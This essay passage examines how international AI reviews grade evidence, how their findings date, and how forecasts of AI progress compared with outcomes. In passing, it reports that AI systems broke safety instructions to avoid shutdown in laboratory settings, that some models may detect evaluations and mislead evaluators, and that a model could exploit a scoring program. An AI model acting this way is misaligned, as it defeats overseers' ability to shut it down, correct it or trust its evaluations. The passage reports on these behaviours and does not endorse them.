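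Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE, which sorts the evidence on each outcome into high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for:

- a high risk of bias;
- results that disagree;
- evidence about different people or treatments from those in question;
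- a wide margin of error;
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

A reviewer might apply this grading to AI evidence such as the trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The trial was randomised, so its evidence would start at high certainty. To judge whether today's models help novices, the reviewer would lower the grade once because so few people succeeded, and again because the trial tested models from mid-2025. The reviewer would then report low certainty and give both reasons, which is more useful than writing "could not rule out" because the reasons show what a better study would need.

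Grades could also make reviews more consistent. The UN panel describes the pace of progress in three ways. It calls progress "in some areas accelerating" in the executive summary, states that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities" in the first chapter, and calls improvement "potentially accelerating" in the chapter on AI science. A reader can't tell whether these are three judgements or one. If the panel had been required to grade the claim, somebody would probably have noticed the differences in wording.

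One argument against standardized probability labels is that readers misinterpret them. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, readers of IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the official definition, even when they could consult it. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Experts can also misuse the scales. A 2010 review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, found that some authors had assigned high confidence to statements with little evidence behind them.

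The medical scale, GRADE, also suits AI poorly. It was built to judge the effects of treatments, where one patient's recovery proves little. But one well-checked case may be enough to show that a model can do something, and a computer-checked proof is about as certain as evidence gets, even without a trial. A scale that ranked trials highest would undervalue the best evidence in the field. Its grades would also go out of date quickly, because certainty about one model only partly carries over to the next.

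These objections count against copying either system in full, but not against grading itself. The most useful reform would probably be for reviews to grade their inferences and report measurements as numbers. A review would give dates and a source for the rise in the best score on GPQA Diamond, without a confidence level. It might assign medium confidence to the inference that models reason well about unfamiliar science, and low confidence to the inference that they would be equally useful in a laboratory. Readers could then see which step the reviewers doubted.

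### Criticism from several sides

Some critics think the reviews, or the evidence they use, make AI look more capable than it is. Witkin's and Naam's criticisms of METR's graph apply to both documents, since both rely on it. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, who contributed to both editions of the Safety Report, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness and that adoption will take decades. The UN panel's wording is sometimes open to this criticism. Its executive summary says that AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings", but its chapter on measurement omits this qualification and calls deception "increasingly observed in practice".

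The reviewers mainly answer these critics by pointing to the evidence dilemma, which is that by the time the proof is complete, it may be too late to act. This is a good reason to report early signs of danger, but not to leave out where the signs came from. The Safety Report gives a better reply when it describes how uneven the systems' abilities are and how test results differ from performance in practice, which concedes much of what the critics say.

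Others think that expert bodies are too cautious. Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Models were also years ahead of the FrontierMath forecasts reproduced in the Safety Report. The UN panel anticipates part of this complaint by describing its results on AI research as a lower bound. Reviewers could also reply that their job is to describe evidence, and that a bold guess can turn out right without having had strong evidence behind it. But in a field that is improving quickly, a report that waits for strong evidence before acknowledging an ability will usually underestimate what systems can do.

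Reviewers themselves criticize this dependence on companies. The United Nations panel complains that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Asterisks show this dependence but don't reduce it. Excluding company data would be worse, because no one else can supply much of it. The practical remedy is for reviewers to state which company figures an outsider has reproduced.

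The panel also warns that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The panel's own headline chart has the same weakness, because all three of its benchmarks are in English. The panel sometimes gives little detail about evidence from elsewhere. For example, it reports that a national health app's AI assistant sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival, but doesn't identify the country or give the number of cases.

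The Safety Report's writers come almost entirely from institutions in North America and Europe, although its advisory panel is much broader, with nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and China. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing and data. Bengio's answer is that his report concentrates on risks at the frontier while the UN panel covers the broader issues. That division is reasonable for topics such as copyright but works less well for language. A frontier model's abilities and safeguards can both be weaker in Amharic than in English, so a review based mainly on tests in English does not fully describe the frontier.

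## How fast findings go out of date, and the remedies

Even a precisely worded finding goes out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its estimate of the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete matched METR's result for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

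### Where the delay comes from

Five intervals pass between a new model's release and someone reading about it in a review. They added up to 15 months for someone who read the GPT-5 estimate in the Safety Report in early November 2026.

| Interval | Dates for the GPT-5 estimate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Model release to test | METR tested GPT-5 before its release on 7 August 2025 | None |
| Test to paper | METR published its estimate in August 2025 | Under a month |
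| Paper to cut-off date | August to the end of November 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Cut-off date to publication | 1 December 2025 to 3 February 2026 | 2 months |
| Publication to reading | 3 February to early November 2026 | 9 months |

The first two intervals are usually longer. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model entirely. Trials with people take longer still. The Safety Report's evidence that AI slowed experienced programmers comes from tools available in early 2025, and its figures on everyday knowledge of the United States and Ethiopia come from models available in 2024. Developers also keep some models internal for months before release, which adds a delay whose length outsiders can rarely determine.

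The last interval in the table is the longest. If people consult a yearly report evenly through the year, they read it six months after publication on average. Publishing twice a year would cut that average to three months, which would save more time than eliminating the two-month gap between the cut-off date and publication.

A finding can also go out of date without a new model, when the measurement is revised. On 29 January 2026, five days before the Safety Report appeared, METR released a revised task set that raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. The Safety Report's "just over two hours" was already too low for GPT-5 by METR's newest measurement. It was even further below the frontier, because Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in November with a horizon of nearly five hours.

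### The late note on o3

The first edition had this problem before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025. In between, on 20 December, OpenAI announced early results for o3, a reasoning model that did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning.

In a note he added as chair, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He also pointed out that the public had no information about o3's real-world performance, particularly on open-ended tasks.

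The note reached readers less than six weeks after OpenAI announced o3, which is very fast for an international review. Publishing so soon meant relying on thin evidence, because most of the results came from OpenAI and most outsiders could not try o3 until the company released it in April. Bengio handled this well by reporting the scores without drawing firm conclusions about risk from them. By October, Bengio and colleagues were describing reasoning models as unremarkable tools that millions of people used every day.

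### Turning months into a factor

If a quantity doubles every d months, a figure that is L months old is too low by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table applies this to time horizons.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (cut-off date to publication) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 months (GPT-5's release to publication) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
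| 15 months (GPT-5's release to a November reader) | 4.4 | 13.5 | 18 |

The slowest rate is from METR's original paper and the fastest is from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026. The United Nations panel cites doubling times of four to seven months. After 15 months, projections from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of three.

Small errors in the doubling time compound in the same way. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by up to 10%, the upper limit on the changes in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the true growth factor after 15 months could be anywhere from 14 to 25.

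The actual increase was less than 18-fold. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, about 12 times METR's original estimate for GPT-5 and 8 times its revised one. They used harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the latest doubling time overstates how fast time horizons grew over the whole period.

This arithmetic works for time horizons because they are measured in time, have a true zero and have grown roughly exponentially. A horizon 18 times as long means tasks that take people 18 times as long. General ability has no such unit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 15 months at the recent pace adds about 17 points, but that gain can't be expressed as a multiple because the index's zero is arbitrary. Percentage scores can't keep doubling either. The best score on GPQA Diamond was 85% in October 2025, so it could rise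 by at most 15 points.

The factor of 18 therefore does not show that AI became 18 times as capable or useful in the time the Safety Report took to reach its readers. Applying it to legal advice, for example, would be even less justified, because Epoch AI's evidence of a speed-up comes mainly from mathematics and programming.

### Five statements from February 2026

The formula can update a number, but it doesn't show which of a review's conclusions no longer hold. To find those, someone has to compare each conclusion with newer evidence.

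| Statement in the February 2026 Safety Report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI cannot solve mathematics and science problems that require novel insight | Overtaken |
| Reliable automation of long or complex tasks is infeasible | Overtaken for well-specified software tasks; still holds for much other work |
| AI cannot do useful household work through robots | Cannot be judged |
| AI performs worse in languages with little digital presence | Still holds |
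| Tests do not reliably reflect performance in the real world | Still holds |

The first statement failed most clearly. The Safety Report listed it among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Nine months later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community certified the proof. The experts had good evidence that models could solve exam-style problems, but they seem to have expected a wider gap between that skill and original work.

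The claim and the figures in the second statement need to be considered separately. The Safety Report states that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible", and supports this with time horizons of about two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The figures were out of date within two months of publication. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April, about seven times the Safety Report's figure.

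The conclusion has lasted better for ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI is only one employer, its standard is demanding, and a model can be very useful without meeting it. But OpenAI's records support the same conclusion. In October, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

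The evidence on robots has changed, but it still doesn't show whether general-purpose models could do housework. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's account of robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture under the control of Claude Fable 5.2. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other frontier models tested in the same way and most systems built specifically to control robots. General-purpose models can clearly now operate robots. However, a video of successes doesn't show how often the robots failed, and success in a simulator is weak evidence of success in an unfamiliar kitchen.

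The statement about languages still holds, but the figure behind it is out of date. In July, the UN panel listed the lack of strong performance across languages and cultures as a limitation of AI. The Safety Report's example was an average score of 12% on questions about everyday life in Ethiopia. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released ten months before the Safety Report came out, later scored 35% on such questions in Amharic, though it still did far better on questions about the United States.

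Hong's results also support the fifth statement, because two of the models that fell short, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are the top two models on Epoch AI's index.

Five statements are too few to give a failure rate, but the last two survived because they are comparisons, which can stay true while every system improves. A claim that no system can do something becomes false as soon as one system does it, so in a fast-moving field these claims probably go out of date soonest.

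### How the forecasts did

Readers could in principle use forecasts to judge what to expect after the cut-off date. The Safety Report gives a median forecast of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, but the UN panel reported a best score of 88% in July 2026.

The two documents describe the problems differently. According to the Safety Report, the forecast was about undergraduate-level problems, while the panel's score covers the benchmark's first three tiers, which run from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level. If the experts forecast only the easier problems, models beat the forecast on a harder set. If they forecast all three tiers, the forecast and the score cover the same problems. Models would still have beaten the forecast with the fourth and hardest tier included, because Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on that too.

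Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems after the experts had made their forecasts, and the corrections raised scores. The experts were therefore predicting results on a test with a lower achievable maximum. This probably explains only part of the forecasting error, since models also improved greatly on other mathematics over the same period.

Todd joined the institute's forecasting panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's.

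| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
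| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. His own forecasts about AI in mathematics were also poor. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

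Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores by much more than they underestimated its use and revenue, which is another reason not to infer its effects from its scores, or the reverse. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated small score gains on hard tests as small improvements in ability. He now considers a rise from 2% to 4% about as large as one from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curve used for capability indexes supports this. With a slope of 1, the first rise takes 0.71 units of ability and the second 0.81,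 while a rise from 10% to 12% takes only 0.2.

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI research becomes automated and leads rapidly to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The estimate depends on how they group the predictions. In February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%.

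It is also easy to reject a forecast too soon. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter called it strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The curve was wrong about 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026.

Todd's scorecard covers only 18 months, in which progress was unusually fast, and he chose which forecasts to include. It is good evidence that forecasts from 2025 were too low, but it doesn't show that today's are. Forecasters who have raised their expectations could overshoot if progress slows.

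### Shorter reports, more often

Bengio and colleagues introduced the Key Updates because they concluded that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) lists the main findings of the first update: AI had improved in mathematics, coding and scientific research, systems were getting better at acting autonomously, and some might detect evaluations and mislead evaluators.

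That update came out two months after GPT-5's release, compared with six for the full report. It kept the expert advisers but covered far fewer subjects. A shorter schedule leaves other researchers less time to repeat a result or find a fault in it, so an update has to rely more on developers' recent announcements. The update still went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues gave the best FrontierMath score in October as about 25%, and Todd puts it at 40% by the end of the year.

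The UN panel plans to update its report progressively and to publish briefs on particular subjects as developments arise, because it accepts that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". A brief on a single subject needs fewer specialists, but the panel works by broad consensus among 40 members. Briefs will take much longer if all of them must agree, though fewer people will catch mistakes if a few members write alone. The Preliminary Report, which the panel wrote in under three months, already contains mistakes of that kind.

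Readers may also come across an old document in a series of updates without knowing that a newer one contradicts it. Each brief should list the earlier statements it replaces, and the publisher should mark those statements in the online version of the original.

### Continuously updated databases

Medical researchers sometimes keep a "living" systematic review, which they update as new studies appear. The Safety Report acknowledges that AI has no comprehensive equivalent and describes existing reviews, including itself, as static snapshots. The closest substitutes are databases such as Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores and METR's page of time horizons.

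A database can give readers a result within days of a test, so it removes nearly all the delay after the second interval. But nobody weighs a new score against trials, usage records and contrary results before it appears, as reviewers would, and the database omits subjects that have no good test.

Database entries can also change after someone has cited them. METR's revision in January, for example, cut its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by more than half. METR sensibly keeps the original estimates online, along with the raw data and analysis code. A reviewer who cites a database should give the version and the date.

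Updating a review frequently does not help once the test is too easy for the models. Lee warned in April 2026 that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR did not publish results on harder tasks until November. The slowest part of a living review may therefore be the testing, and changing how reviews are published cannot speed that up.

### Dates and extrapolation

Stating a cut-off date takes no effort and doesn't weaken checking, but it doesn't speed up publication either. It tells readers only the earliest date from which they need newer evidence. In November 2026, the GPT-5 estimate was 15 months old and the results on Ethiopian culture were at least 22 months old, although the Safety Report's cut-off date of December 2025 suggested a lag of only 11 months. Giving the model's name and release date beside each important figure would be much more informative.

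The fastest remedy is to extrapolate a measured trend to the day of publication. In February 2026, a reviewer could have taken GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and added six months of growth, which gives about 4 hours 10 minutes at the low end of the UN panel's range of growth rates and 6 hours 30 minutes at the high end. METR estimated 6 hours for GPT-5.2, from December, and a very uncertain 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The extrapolation would have been too low, but much closer than the published figure of two hours.

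The Safety Report projected that by 2027 agents would complete tasks of several hours with an 80% success rate, assuming that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months. Agents reached three hours in April 2026.

An extrapolated figure is unchecked, because it describes models that nobody has tested. It also assumes that the pace of progress stays the same. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the line through Anthropic's internal test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. Extending the earlier line would soon have given estimates that were too low, and if progress slowed, extrapolated estimates would be too high.

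Extending a benchmark trend can also take it further from real work, as Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Reviewers should therefore print the extrapolation beside the measurement, label it clearly, give a range and limit it to the few months between the test and publication. Readers can then ignore it if they don't trust the trend.

None of these remedies would have caught the Safety Report's most serious error, the claim about novel insight, unless somebody had thought to look for it. With little extra work, a review could also publish a list of the things it says AI systems cannot do, each with the result that would disprove it. Two or three specialists could check the list after every major release and flag any statement that had failed, leaving the explanation to the next edition. Before flagging a statement, they would need to verify the result, because it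 would not count if the model had found the answer online or exploited the scoring program.
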